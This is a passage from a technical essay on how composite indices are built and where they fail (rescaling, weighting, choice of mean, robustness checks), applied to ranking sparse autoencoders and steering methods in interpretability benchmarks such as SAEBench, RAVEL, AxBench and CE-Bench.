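The opponent chooses the weights that make the higher of A's and B's ratings as low as possible. Let $w$ be the total weight on sparsity and the explanation score, with the rest on loss recovered and disentanglement. A's rating is then $w$ and B's is $1 - w/3$, so the higher rating is lowest where the two are equal, at $w = 0.75$. Probing gets no weight because A and B both score above 0.75 on it, so weighting it would not lower the higher rating.

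Adding mean squared error and explained variance, with the same rescaled values as loss recovered, spreads the quarter of the weight that was on two metrics over four. A and B both stay at 0.75, so the duplicates that gave B a majority don't affect the comparison between them. C's rating falls from 0.448 to 0.443 because this game has several equilibria and the rule for choosing between them now spreads the weight differently. The protection against duplicates is exact only when the equilibrium is unique.

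The example also shows a drawback of the method. A and B tie, and such ties are typical because every candidate in the equilibrium mix must have the same rating. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, the human player tied for first with the best AI agents, which had scored higher than the human on a plain average.

The weights also depend on which candidates are in the comparison. If A is removed and the other rescaled scores stay the same, B is the best candidate on every metric, and the opponent moves all the weight to B's two lowest scores, sparsity and the explanation score. Fidelity then gets no weight, although no one's opinion of its importance has changed.

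Small changes in the scores can cause large jumps in the ratings, which is a serious drawback when the scores are as noisy as SAEBench's. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three agents are tied at 0, and the second agent's rating drops abruptly to about −1.5 as one parameter passes 0.5.

The user also loses control of the weights, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that if a method ignores copies, users can't mark a task as more important, because counting it twice has no effect. It also warns that the rating can depend on only a few tasks, however many are available. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), Nash averaging is a rediscovery of an existing voting method called maximal lotteries, extended to a wider range of scores.

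SAEs often allow a simpler fix, because the worst duplicates are easy to spot. One can keep one reconstruction score and one setting of each test, and drop the rest before combining the scores. This takes judgement, which Nash averaging is meant to avoid, but at least anyone who reads the list of metrics can see what was chosen.

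## How a composite index is built

A composite index turns each candidate's scores into one number in four steps. The builder orients every score so that higher is better, rescales the scores so that they can be added, gives each one a weight, and combines them with some kind of average. A choice at any of these steps can change the winner. The invented example below shows this, with the scores on all five metrics treated as exact, even on probing, where A's lead over B is smaller than the noise.

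Most methods for building composite indices come from people who rank countries. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The same arithmetic works for ranking dictionaries.

### Orienting and rescaling

Higher is already better for four of the five scores in the example, but L0 has to be reversed. One way is to subtract L0 from a constant, which treats the step from 40 to 60 active latents as equal to the step from 80 to 100. Another is to take 1/L0, which makes the first step more than three times as large as the second. The right choice depends on how much harder each extra latent makes the user's work.

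Three rescalings are common. Let $x_{im}$ be the oriented score of candidate $i$ on metric $m$.

$$\text{min-max: } \frac{x_{im} - \min_j x_{jm}}{\max_j x_{jm} - \min_j x_{jm}} \qquad \text{z-score: } \frac{x_{im} - \mu_m}{\sigma_m} \qquad \text{ratio: } \frac{x_{im}}{x_{bm}}$$

Min-max gives the worst candidate 0 and the best 1. The z-score counts how many standard deviations $\sigma_m$ a candidate lies above the mean $\mu_m$. The ratio compares each candidate with a chosen baseline $b$. These are the plain averages of the five rescaled scores in the example, with L0 subtracted in the first two rows and inverted in the last:

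| Rescaling | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| z-score | 0.17 | 0.78 | −0.19 | −0.76 |
| Ratio to D | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

B ranks first under the first two methods, and A ranks first under the third. The ratio method favours A because L0 varies proportionally much more than the other metrics. A is 2.5 times as sparse as D, while every other ratio for A or B is within 10% of 1.

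Min-max has a different weakness, because its scores depend on which candidates are compared. If the researcher drops C and D, which B beats on every metric, and repeats the calculation, A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.40. With only two candidates, min-max gives 1 to the better one and 0 to the worse one on every metric, however small the gap, so the index becomes a majority vote. A's 0.01 lead on probing now counts as much as B's 0.12 lead on disentanglement. The z-score has the same problem and also puts A first when only A and B remain.

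One remedy is to fix the ends of each scale in advance, so that a candidate's score doesn't depend on which others are in the comparison. Suppose L0 runs from 200 (worst) to 20 (best), the range researchers normally consider. The explanation score starts at 0.71, what a judge gets by always answering "inactive", and probing starts at 0.65, the accuracy of raw activations. Both end at 1. Disentanglement runs from 0 to 0.87, the score a specially trained intervention reached, and loss recovered runs from 0 to 1. The averages are then 0.683 for A and 0.677 for B. But someone might reasonably object that no usable SAE recovers less than 0.9 of the loss, and start that scale at 0.9 instead. Then B wins, 0.66 to 0.59, because narrowing a scale has the same effect as raising its weight.

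### What a weight means

The usual index is a weighted sum of the rescaled scores $s_{im}$:

$$I_i = \sum_m w_m s_{im}, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

In a weighted sum, the weights set the trade-offs between metrics. The ratio $w_m/w_k$ is how much score $k$ has to rise to make up for a one-unit fall in score $m$. People tend to misread $w_m$ as the importance of metric $m$, a confusion the OECD warns about. The OECD also notes that weighting all metrics equally is still a choice of weights.

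The exchange rate between metrics in raw units also depends on the rescaling. Min-max divides each score by its range $R_m$, so a unit of raw score $m$ is worth $w_m/R_m$. In the four-dictionary example, the ranges are 60 for L0, 0.04 for loss recovered and 0.05 for probing. With equal weights, 0.01 of loss recovered is worth 15 active latents or 0.0125 of probing accuracy. Removing C and D shrinks the ranges for L0 and probing to 20 and 0.01, so the same 0.01 of loss recovered is worth 5 latents or 0.0025 of probing accuracy, even though the weights are still equal.

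It is easier to ask users about these trade-off rates than about the importance of each metric. For example, someone who has tried to read the latents can say how many more active latents per token they would accept for 0.01 more loss recovered. Their answer also stays the same when a candidate is added or removed.

A component's influence on an index can differ from its weight, even after rescaling. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives publications, teaching and administrative work equal weight. They measure each component's influence by its squared correlation with the final index. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, the influence is 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the others. Standardising the scores removes that difference. But if teaching and administration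 then have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, each has an influence of 0.66 and publications only 0.23, so teaching counts for nearly three times as much as publishing.

The same calculation on the invented example, with min-max scores and equal weights, gives 0.58 for both sparsity and the explanation score, 0.51 for probing, 0.09 for loss recovered and 0.07 for disentanglement. Four candidates are too few for these figures to be very reliable, but it is clear enough why the first three are higher. Those metrics rank the dictionaries almost identically, so they move the index in the same direction.

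Paruolo and colleagues checked six published indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables. The stated weights rarely matched the measured influence. Correlations in the data often meant that no set of non-negative weights could have produced the influence the builders said they wanted.

Builders have tried various ways to avoid choosing the weights themselves. They ask experts to divide 100 points among the metrics, which the OECD considers workable for up to about ten metrics. They also derive weights statistically from the correlations between metrics, but such weights only correct for overlap and don't reflect how much each metric matters. The weighting method can change the ranking. In the OECD's worked example, which ranks 23 countries on eight measures of technology, South Korea comes fifth with equal weights and second with weights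 from experts' pairwise comparisons of the measures.

### Three means and how much they forgive

The weighted sum is an arithmetic mean. The two common alternatives are the geometric and harmonic means:

$$A = \sum_m w_m s_m, \qquad G = \prod_m s_m^{\,w_m}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{\sum_m w_m / s_m}.$$

Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means differ in compensation, which is how far a high score on one metric can offset a low score on another. In an OECD example, one country has scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1, and another has four scores of 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6. The first country's geometric mean is 2.14 and its harmonic mean is 1.31, while the second country's are both 6.

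A single formula covers all three. Suppose metric $m$ falls slightly. The rise in metric $k$ that keeps the index level, per unit of the fall, is

$$\frac{w_m}{w_k}\left(\frac{s_k}{s_m}\right)^{r},$$

with $r = 0$ for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric and 2 for the harmonic. Take two metrics with equal weight, where a dictionary scores 0.2 on one and 0.8 on the other. To offset a loss of 0.01 on the weak metric, it needs about 0.01 on the strong one under the arithmetic mean, 0.04 under the geometric and 0.16 under the harmonic.

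The harmonic mean also cannot exceed $s_m/w_m$ for any metric $m$, so with two equally weighted scores it stays below twice the lower one. This makes it a natural choice when failure on one metric ruins the result, as in the steering scores that Wang and colleagues used.

Neither the geometric nor the harmonic mean works well after min-max scaling, because the scaling gives the worst dictionary on each metric a zero, and one zero makes the whole index zero. In the example, A is worst on loss recovered, C on probing and D on sparsity, so the geometric mean is 0 for all three and 0.81 for B. A dictionary gets the same zero whether it is last by a small margin or a large one.

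### Units, and the case for the geometric mean

Whether a mean gives a stable ranking depends on the type of scale its inputs use. On an ordinal scale, such as restaurant ratings, only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so any relabelling that preserves the order is equally valid. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are also meaningful but the zero is arbitrary, so $x$ can become $ax + b$ with $a > 0$. On a ratio scale, such as length, the zero is meaningful and only the unit is arbitrary, so $x$ can become $ax$ with $a > 0$.

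| What can change freely | Mean of raw scores that keeps its order |
|---|---|
| Order-preserving relabelling of each metric (ordinal) | none of the three |
| The zero of each metric, with one unit shared by all (interval) | arithmetic |
| The unit of each metric separately (ratio, positive scores) | geometric |

The last two rows are results by Ebert and Welsch that the OECD reports. Adding a constant $b_m$ to metric $m$ adds $w_m b_m$ to every candidate's arithmetic mean, so the order stays the same. Multiplying metric $m$ by $a_m$ multiplies every candidate's geometric mean by $a_m^{w_m}$, which also preserves the order. However, multiplying a metric by a constant can change the order of the arithmetic means, and adding a constant can change the order of the geometric means. If both the zero and the unit of every metric are arbitrary, the ranking from any average of the raw scores can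 depend on those arbitrary choices.

In the invented example, rescaling sparsity reverses the order of A and B. With sparsity expressed as 1/L0, the arithmetic mean of the five raw scores is 0.64 for A and 0.67 for B. With sparsity expressed as 100/L0, which contains the same information, the mean is 1.14 for A and 1.00 for B.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, made this argument about computer benchmarks, where people normally divided each machine's results by those of a reference machine and then averaged the ratios. Suppose a user of the invented dictionaries cares only about sparsity and disentanglement, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and averages ratios in the same way. Whichever dictionary is the baseline then loses. With B as the baseline, A scores $0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.7 \times 0.833 = 1.03$, so A is 3% better than B. With A as the baseline, B scores $0.3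 \times 0.667 + 0.7 \times 1.2 = 1.04$, so B is 4% better than A.

The geometric mean can't do this, because dividing every score by a baseline just divides the whole index by the baseline's own index:

$$G\!\left(\frac{x_i}{x_b}\right) = \frac{G(x_i)}{G(x_b)}.$$

It puts B ahead by 0.6% whichever baseline the user picks.

With equal weights and L0 inverted, the geometric mean of the five raw scores puts A about 4% ahead of B. That lead comes from L0, where A is 50% sparser than B. The largest gap on any other metric is B's 20% lead on disentanglement, and without L0, B is about 5% ahead. The geometric mean treats equal percentage changes as equal, so a metric that varies by large factors dominates one that varies between 0.95 and 0.99.

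This would be fine if percentages meant the same thing on every metric, but most SAE scores have no natural zero. For example, instead of loss recovered, researchers could just as well report the loss that the SAE fails to recover, which is 0.05 for A and 0.01 for B. Inverting that loss and using it in the same geometric mean puts B 31% ahead of A. Absorption is similarly ambiguous. In the four dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues compared, Matryoshka's 0.980 on one minus absorption is 1.3 times BatchTopK's 0.750, but its absorption of 0.020 is less than a twelfth of BatchTopK's 0.250. Replacing a score with its complement can therefore change the index a great deal even though the SAE is the same. Changing a metric's unit doesn't affect a ranking by geometric mean, but moving its zero can, and that is the main concern with SAE metrics.

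Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, raised a different objection, that a consistent answer can still be wrong. In his example, three computers each run two programs of 100 million operations. The means below are of speeds, in millions of operations per second.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds for program 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
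| Seconds for program 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 3 finishes the two programs soonest, followed by computer 2 and then computer 1. The arithmetic mean of their speeds gives the opposite order, and the geometric mean rates computers 1 and 2 as equal, although computer 1 takes nine times as long. Only the harmonic mean ranks all three correctly, because it equals total operations divided by total time. Smith recommends starting from the quantity that matters and using whichever mean tracks it.

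That settles the question for computers because running times can be added. The same reasoning applies within some SAE scores. The arithmetic mean of probing accuracy over datasets of equal size is the share of all texts classified correctly. The reasoning doesn't apply across the five metrics in the example, because adding active latents to recovered loss gives no meaningful quantity. Whether unlike scores can share a unit is a separate problem that no choice of mean solves.

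### Ruling out compensation

If a gain on one metric should never make up for a loss on another, as with economic output and environmental damage, the OECD advises against both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. It suggests comparing candidates in pairs instead. In each pair, the candidate that does better on a metric gets that metric's whole weight. Weights then do express importance, and the metrics don't need rescaling. With equal weights, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. This is effectively a voting rule, and it ignores the size of each lead, so a negligible advantage counts as much as a large one.

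A minimum requirement is a gentler way to block compensation. SAEBench's unlearning test already sets one by limiting how far accuracy on unrelated subjects may fall. Among the invented dictionaries, requiring a loss recovered of at least 0.96 would eliminate A, and B would beat the remaining two on every metric. The user would still have to justify choosing 0.96 rather than 0.95, but a threshold is often easier to defend than a full set of exchange rates between metrics.

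The choice between these methods can greatly change a country's rank. With equal weights throughout, South Korea ranks fifth of 23 countries in the OECD's technology example under the arithmetic mean, ninth under the pairwise method and sixteenth under the geometric mean. Finland and the United States stay in the top three under all of them.

### The objection that weights are arbitrary

Karvonen and colleagues refused to combine SAEBench's metrics partly because any weights would be arbitrary. Evidence from country rankings supports their worry. The OECD's Better Life Index scores 36 countries on eleven aspects of well-being and lets visitors to its website set their own weights. In *Rank-optimal weighting*, Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016) used a computer to search for the weights that would rank each country as high as possible, and found that 19 of the 36 could come first. Many of those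 wins relied on giving zero weight to most aspects, which defeats the purpose of a composite index, and the researchers suggest requiring a minimum weight for each aspect.

The best reply is to publish the whole set of weights under which each candidate wins, rather than defend one choice. For the example, with min-max scaling over all four dictionaries, A beats B exactly when

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(w_{\text{sparsity}} + w_{\text{explanation}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{5}\, w_{\text{probing}} \;>\; w_{\text{loss recovered}} + w_{\text{disentanglement}}.$$

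If sparsity, the explanation score and probing share their weight equally, A wins only when loss recovered and disentanglement together get less than about 22% of the total weight. C and D never win, whatever the weights. B is the better choice for readers who want to edit facts inside the model and for most readers with mixed aims. A suits only readers who care very little about fidelity and editing.

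This turns a disputed ranking into a few firm statements and a few conditional ones. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, call a comparison robust if no alternative weights in a given set reverse it. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) explains a related method that separates necessary preferences, which hold for every acceptable set of weights, from possible ones, which hold for at least one. Here B is necessarily better than C and D, while A and B are each possibly better than the other.

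One can also ask how *large* each winning set is. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) describes, finds the weights that put a candidate in each rank and measures their share of all weights. If every combination of five non-negative weights is equally likely, A comes first in 22% of them and B in 78%. (The match with the 22% threshold above is a coincidence.)

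These shares depend on which weights the analyst allows and how likely each is, so they can't be read simply as probabilities that A is best. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) addresses how to obtain the probability distribution over weights that the method needs. Even a 10% minimum weight for every metric lowers A's share from 22% to under 2%. If the analyst instead removes C and D from the comparison and rescales, A's share rises to 69%.

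Recent language-model benchmarks increasingly include a simple sensitivity check, in which researchers recompute the ranking under a few other weights. The top and bottom of the ranking usually stay the same, while the middle changes. In *LivingArena* (2026), where models quiz each other, GPT-5.5 stays first at every weighting of asking against answering, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview drops from second to fifth once asking gets a quarter of the weight. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four models lead under every rule tried, but the order of the first three depends on the weights. The check can also reveal an unstable ranking. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scores language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and using only two of its index's five components produces a ranking that has a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with the original. Its main finding, that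 a simple statistical model fitted to the same respondents beats every language model, holds under all the weightings.

Varying only the weights misses the effect of the other choices, which is hard to predict. Replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean moves each country by only 1.13 places on average in *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks countries by how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, but the same switch moved South Korea down eleven places in the OECD's example. The OECD therefore recommends varying the list of metrics, the rescaling, the weights and the mean together, and reporting the range of ranks each candidate gets. In the invented example, B would always come first or second, because it beats C and D on every metric. A could come anywhere from first to last, because it is the worst of the four on loss recovered and disentanglement.

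The choice of weights for the set remains open. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, point out that earlier robustness tests gave little guidance on this. Their method starts from an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each component, which leaves most of the original dispute unresolved. A lab choosing a dictionary for one job may find it easy to agree on these limits, because the people who will use the dictionary can say how much of one metric they would give up for a gain in another. SAEBench's readers have no common job, and if the set of weights is wide enough, one dictionary can be ranked above another only when it does at least as well on every metric.

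## Composite scores in use in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers routinely combine scores, often without calling the result a composite. Karvonen and colleagues decline to merge SAEBench's metrics, yet one of those metrics, RAVEL disentanglement, is an average of two scores. Steering benchmarks take a mean of three scores. Other teams use a combined score to choose which SAE to study, or adjust each score's weight until the total agrees with a more resource-intensive test.

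### The average inside RAVEL

*RAVEL* (2024) introduced the disentanglement score and used it to compare five families of interpretability methods on Meta's Llama-2-7B. The score averages a cause score, which measures whether an intervention changes the target attribute, and an isolation score, which measures whether it leaves other attributes unchanged.

An edit that changes nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, so its disentanglement is 0.5. In the invented example, dictionary A's 0.60 could mean 0.60 on both halves, or 0.20 on cause and 1.00 on isolation, in which case four out of five edits would fail. Real scores are often in this range. The four dictionaries Ghosh and colleagues compared scored between 0.573 and 0.607.

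Doing nothing scores 0.5 on disentanglement, which also matters for any index that includes that metric. With the fixed scales in the previous section, where disentanglement ran from 0 to 0.87, A beat B by 0.683 to 0.677. If the disentanglement scale starts at 0.5 instead, B wins by 0.63 to 0.60.

A good argument for the average, though, is that it is far more precise than its parts. When Chanin ran the evaluation five times on one SAE, the standard deviation was 0.019 for the cause score and only 0.001 for the average. That is possible only if isolation falls by almost exactly as much as cause rises. Perhaps the trained mask copies slightly more latents in some runs than in others, which would help cause and hurt isolation.

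Only equal weights cancel this noise. If a user puts weight $w$ on cause and $1-w$ on isolation, the standard deviation of the combined score is about $|2w-1| \times 0.019$. A weight of 0.7 on cause gives 0.0076, which raises the minimum reliable difference from 0.004 to about 0.03. A user who mainly wants edits to succeed therefore can't rely on the precision of the published score.

### Harmonic means in steering benchmarks

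Steering benchmarks usually use a harmonic mean so that methods get no credit for doing nothing. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of getting Gemma-2 models to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. It uses 500 concepts and scores each answer as Wang and colleagues did, by the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings (0, 1 or 2) for concept, instruction-following and fluency. The score is zero if any rating is zero.

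An answer can therefore score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so a method's average shows roughly how many of its answers had a zero rating. If the average is 0.165, for example, at least 83% of the answers had one.

| Method | Overall score | Answers with a zero rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking for the concept in words) | 0.894 | 11–55% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | 39–69% |
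| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 46–73% |
| DiffMean (difference between average activations with and without the concept) | 0.239 | 76–88% |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 84–92% |

An overall score of 0 doesn't show which rating was zero, since steering that is too weak leaves the concept out and steering that is too strong produces gibberish. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, looked at the concept rating separately. They chose and labelled SAE latents using the tags on Stack Exchange posts instead of descriptions written by language models. With these latents, SAE steering came close to LoRA on the overall score but stayed behind prompting, while on the concept rating alone the gap to prompting mostly closed. So the remaining difference came largely from damage to the rest of the answer, which would matter a lot in a product but less to someone checking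 whether a latent has the right label.

A harmonic mean also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to several answers that were on the right topic or a closely related one. Each of these mistakes set the whole score to zero.

The score also depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging across answers. Suppose one answer has ratings of 2, 0 and 2 and another has 0, 2 and 2. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings first, which gives 0 for both answers and so an average of 0. Averaging the ratings across answers first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

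The composite also affects the steering strength at which each method is compared. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, picked the one with the best overall score on five instructions, and tested it on five others. Increasing the strength lowered the instruction rating for every steering method, so a user who cares mostly about the concept would pick a stronger setting and might get a different ranking. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) objects that tuning the strength for each concept can hide how sensitive a method is to that choice, and uses one setting throughout for its own method. ReFT-r1's lead over the other steering methods is less likely to depend on how the scores are weighted, because it has the highest concept score at any given instruction score.

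Other papers have nevertheless adopted the composite. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), for example, scores steering with the same kind of mean and reports the best score across six steering strengths. Although an answer that misses the concept scores zero, unsteered models still score above zero on average, presumably because some ordinary answers happen to include the concept. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), three unsteered models score between 0.159 and 0.169, almost the same as the SAE in the table. That test used 50 concepts and partly different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that SAE steering may have gained very little on average.

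The same paper also tries requiring a method's answers for a concept to reach a minimum average score on fluency and instruction-following. Above a minimum of 1.2, the penalty rises sharply, mostly for the methods that steer most strongly, and some concepts drop out. Raising the minimum from 1.4 to 1.5 appears to improve one method's gain over the unsteered model from 96% to 119%, but only because the concepts that method handled badly have dropped out. At 1.7, no concept passes for every method. A minimum requirement works well for choosing among four dictionaries, but here it changes which concepts are tested as well as the ranking.

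AxBench's score also covers only damage visible in the answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured eleven side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness and changes in bias and refusals. They divided each change by the metric's natural range and averaged the eleven with equal weights. Recent methods such as A-PSR, which varies the steering strength from token to token, beat prompting on the AxBench score. But no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects on average.

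Yang and colleagues' average can also hide how side effects are spread across metrics. A-PSR's average side effect on Gemma-2-9B was 0.12, or 1.32 in total over eleven metrics, which could be a modest loss on each metric or a total collapse on one. They also report the metrics separately, which helps distinguish these cases. *Steerable by Design* (2026) leaves the benefit out of the mean. It uses the concept rating to measure steering and the harmonic mean of the other two ratings to measure its side effects, and leaves readers to weigh the two.

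### Picking one SAE from a grid

Researchers can also use a composite score to choose which SAE to study. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs on the representations that two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, produce for about 910,000 CT and MRI images. For each model, they tried 32 configurations, combining four sets of dictionary sizes with eight sparsity settings, and kept the one with the best combined score.

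One ingredient is performance recovery, which is how much of the original representation's accuracy at classifying anatomy survives when a classifier sees only a few latents. The other is monosemanticity, meaning how far a latent tracks a single concept, and it is already a product of two scores:

$$M = C \times S, \qquad S = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log 121}.$$

$C$ measures how much the organs shown in the latent's ten most strongly activating images overlap. It is the number of organs two images share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over all pairs. $S$ measures how concentrated the images are on a few organs. Here $p$ is the distribution of organ counts, $H$ is its entropy, and 121 is the number of organ labels.

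A configuration's monosemanticity is the average of $M$ over its ten best latents. The largest dictionaries have 8,192 latents, so this average leaves out nearly all of them. Larger dictionaries also have more chances to contain ten good latents, which may partly explain why the largest size takes five of the six top-three places across the two models.

| Model | Monosemanticity rank | Performance rank | Combined rank |
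|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| DINOv3 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| | 2 | 14 | 3 |

The winning BiomedParse configuration is near the top on both monosemanticity and recovered performance. The winning DINOv3 configuration is the most monosemantic, but ten of the other 31 configurations recover more performance. Wesp and colleagues call both winners optimal, and acknowledge the trade-off in the DINOv3 case.

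The paper doesn't give the formula for the combined score. Adding the two ranks would produce the published order (5, 9 and 13 for BiomedParse; 12, 14 and 16 for DINOv3), but so might averaging rescaled scores. Without the formula or the underlying scores, a reader can't tell how much performance the DINOv3 choice gave up. The choice matters because the paper's later tests, on image retrieval and on descriptions of latents, use only the two selected SAEs.

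Wesp and colleagues had a better-documented reason for leaving reconstruction out. They found that SAEs can reconstruct a model's representations well even when those representations contain little useful information. When they trained SAEs on a BiomedParse model with random weights, some explained over 90% of the variance in its representations. But the area under the ROC curve for classifying anatomy was at most 0.651 with these SAEs, compared with 0.907 for the trained model's original representation.

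### Weights fitted to another score

A researcher can choose the weight that makes the composite best predict a trusted score, instead of setting it by judgement. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) did this in *CE-Bench* to build a substitute for SAEBench's explanation score that needs no language model as judge. They had a language model write 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. In each pair, one story describes the subject in an extreme form and the other describes its opposite.

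Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the average activations of every latent on the two stories. The contrastive score $C$ is the largest entry of $|V_1 - V_2|$, so it is high if some latent responds very differently to the two stories. The independence score $I$ is the largest entry of $|(V_1 + V_2) - I_{\text{avg}}|$, where $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all pairs. It is high if some latent responds to this subject much more or less than usual. The total is

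$$C + I - \alpha S,$$

where $S$ is larger for SAEs with more active latents. Gulko and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and kept 0.25, which agreed best with the explanation scores.

| Formula | SAE pairs in the same order | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C + I$ | 70.1% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| $C + I - S$ | 75.5% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| $C + I - 0.25\,S$ | 77.3% | 0.71 | 0.70 |

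Gulko and colleagues tuned and tested on the same SAEs. They had explanation scores for 48 SAEs, which form 1,128 pairs, and the three percentages correspond to 791, 852 and 872 of those pairs. Chance agreement would be 50%. They had another 45 SAEs, but no explanation scores for them. They also compared taking the largest entry with two other ways of summarising the latents, using the same measures of agreement, and kept the best.

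This probably inflates the result only slightly, since they chose among only a few options and both values of $\alpha$ in the table improved on $C + I$. A bigger concern is whether the formula carries over to different SAEs. Their architecture and width comparisons only use SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the architecture comparison leaves out Matryoshka. Yet they use the formula to conclude that the model's middle layers are the most interpretable. A better test would fit $\alpha$ on some SAEs and measure agreement on others, ideally from a layer or architecture not used in the fitting.

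The table also lacks a row for sparsity alone. Ranking Ghosh and colleagues' six ReLU SAEs by L0 alone would have put their explanation scores in perfect order. Some of the 77.3% may therefore come from L0, which every SAE paper already reports.

Fitting justifies using the total in place of the explanation score when the real test is too expensive. But it doesn't make 0.25 the right weight for sparsity, because that weight only reflects how sparsity and explanation scores varied together in these 48 SAEs. The weight also depends on how Gulko and colleagues rescaled $C$ and $I$, so 0.25 would mean something else on another scale.

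The CE-Bench total also has the same weaknesses as the explanation score it substitutes for. The explanation score barely changed when Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, and the CE-Bench total couldn't change, because it uses only the latents' activations. Adding the CE-Bench total to an index that already contains L0 and the explanation score would count much the same information a third time. Gulko and colleagues recommend using it as a quick filter during development and using several metrics in the final evaluation.

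### Distance from an ideal candidate

*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) applies eight of the many methods decision analysts have developed for combining criteria to explanations of individual predictions. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which estimate how much each input feature, such as a borrower's income, contributed to a model's decision, and which often disagree.

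The best-known of the eight is TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution). It ranks candidates by how close they are to an imaginary perfect one:

1. Put the scores in a table, with a row for each candidate and a column for each metric.
2. Divide every score by the square root of its column's sum of squares, $r_{ij} = x_{ij} / \sqrt{\sum_i x_{ij}^2}$.
3. Multiply each column by its weight, $v_{ij} = w_j r_{ij}$.
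4. Build an ideal candidate from the best value in every column and an anti-ideal one from the worst values.
5. Measure each candidate's straight-line distance to the ideal ($S_i^+$) and to the anti-ideal ($S_i^-$).
6. Compute the closeness, $S_i^- / (S_i^+ + S_i^-)$, which is 1 for the ideal and 0 for the anti-ideal.
7. Rank the candidates by closeness.

With equal weights, the invented dictionaries come out as follows:

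| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the ideal | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.083 |
| Distance to the anti-ideal | 0.082 | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Closeness | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

A wins because of L0. After step 2, L0 ranges from 0.27 to 0.68 across the four dictionaries, while no other metric varies by more than 0.09. Squaring the gaps in step 5 widens this difference. If min-max scaling replaces step 2, B wins 0.79 to 0.55. TOPSIS is therefore as sensitive to rescaling as a weighted sum, and it still needs weights.

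Chatterjee and colleagues instead use the closeness values as weights for merging the three explanations. They score each explanation on complexity, stability and faithfulness (whether the features it ranks highly are the ones that change the prediction most) and run TOPSIS with equal weights on the three metrics. For each feature, they divide each explanation's closeness by the square of the feature's rank in that explanation, then add up the results to get the score that determines the merged ranking. In preliminary experiments, TOPSIS and EDAS, which measures distance from the average candidate instead of the ideal one, did better than the other six methods. For the merging step, a weighted sum did better than a weighted voting rule.

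All of these comparisons score the merged explanation on the same three metrics that set its weights. Merging could have made those scores worse, so the comparisons are still informative, but they can't show whether the three metrics capture what a user needs from an explanation or whether equal weights suit that user. The complexity formula is a particular problem because it depends only on the number of features and the set of ranks, so any two explanations that rank all the features without ties get the same complexity, whatever order they put the features in.

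The main goal was for the merged explanation never to be the worst on any metric. By average rank over ten predictions per dataset, it mostly met this goal. But on PAKDD2010, one of the three credit-scoring datasets, it tied with Anchor for the worst faithfulness under TOPSIS and had the worst outright under EDAS.

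## Pareto fronts and partial rankings

Every composite index needs exchange rates between metrics, even if the builder only sets them by rescaling. Dominance needs none. With all scores oriented so that higher is better, candidate X dominates candidate Y if

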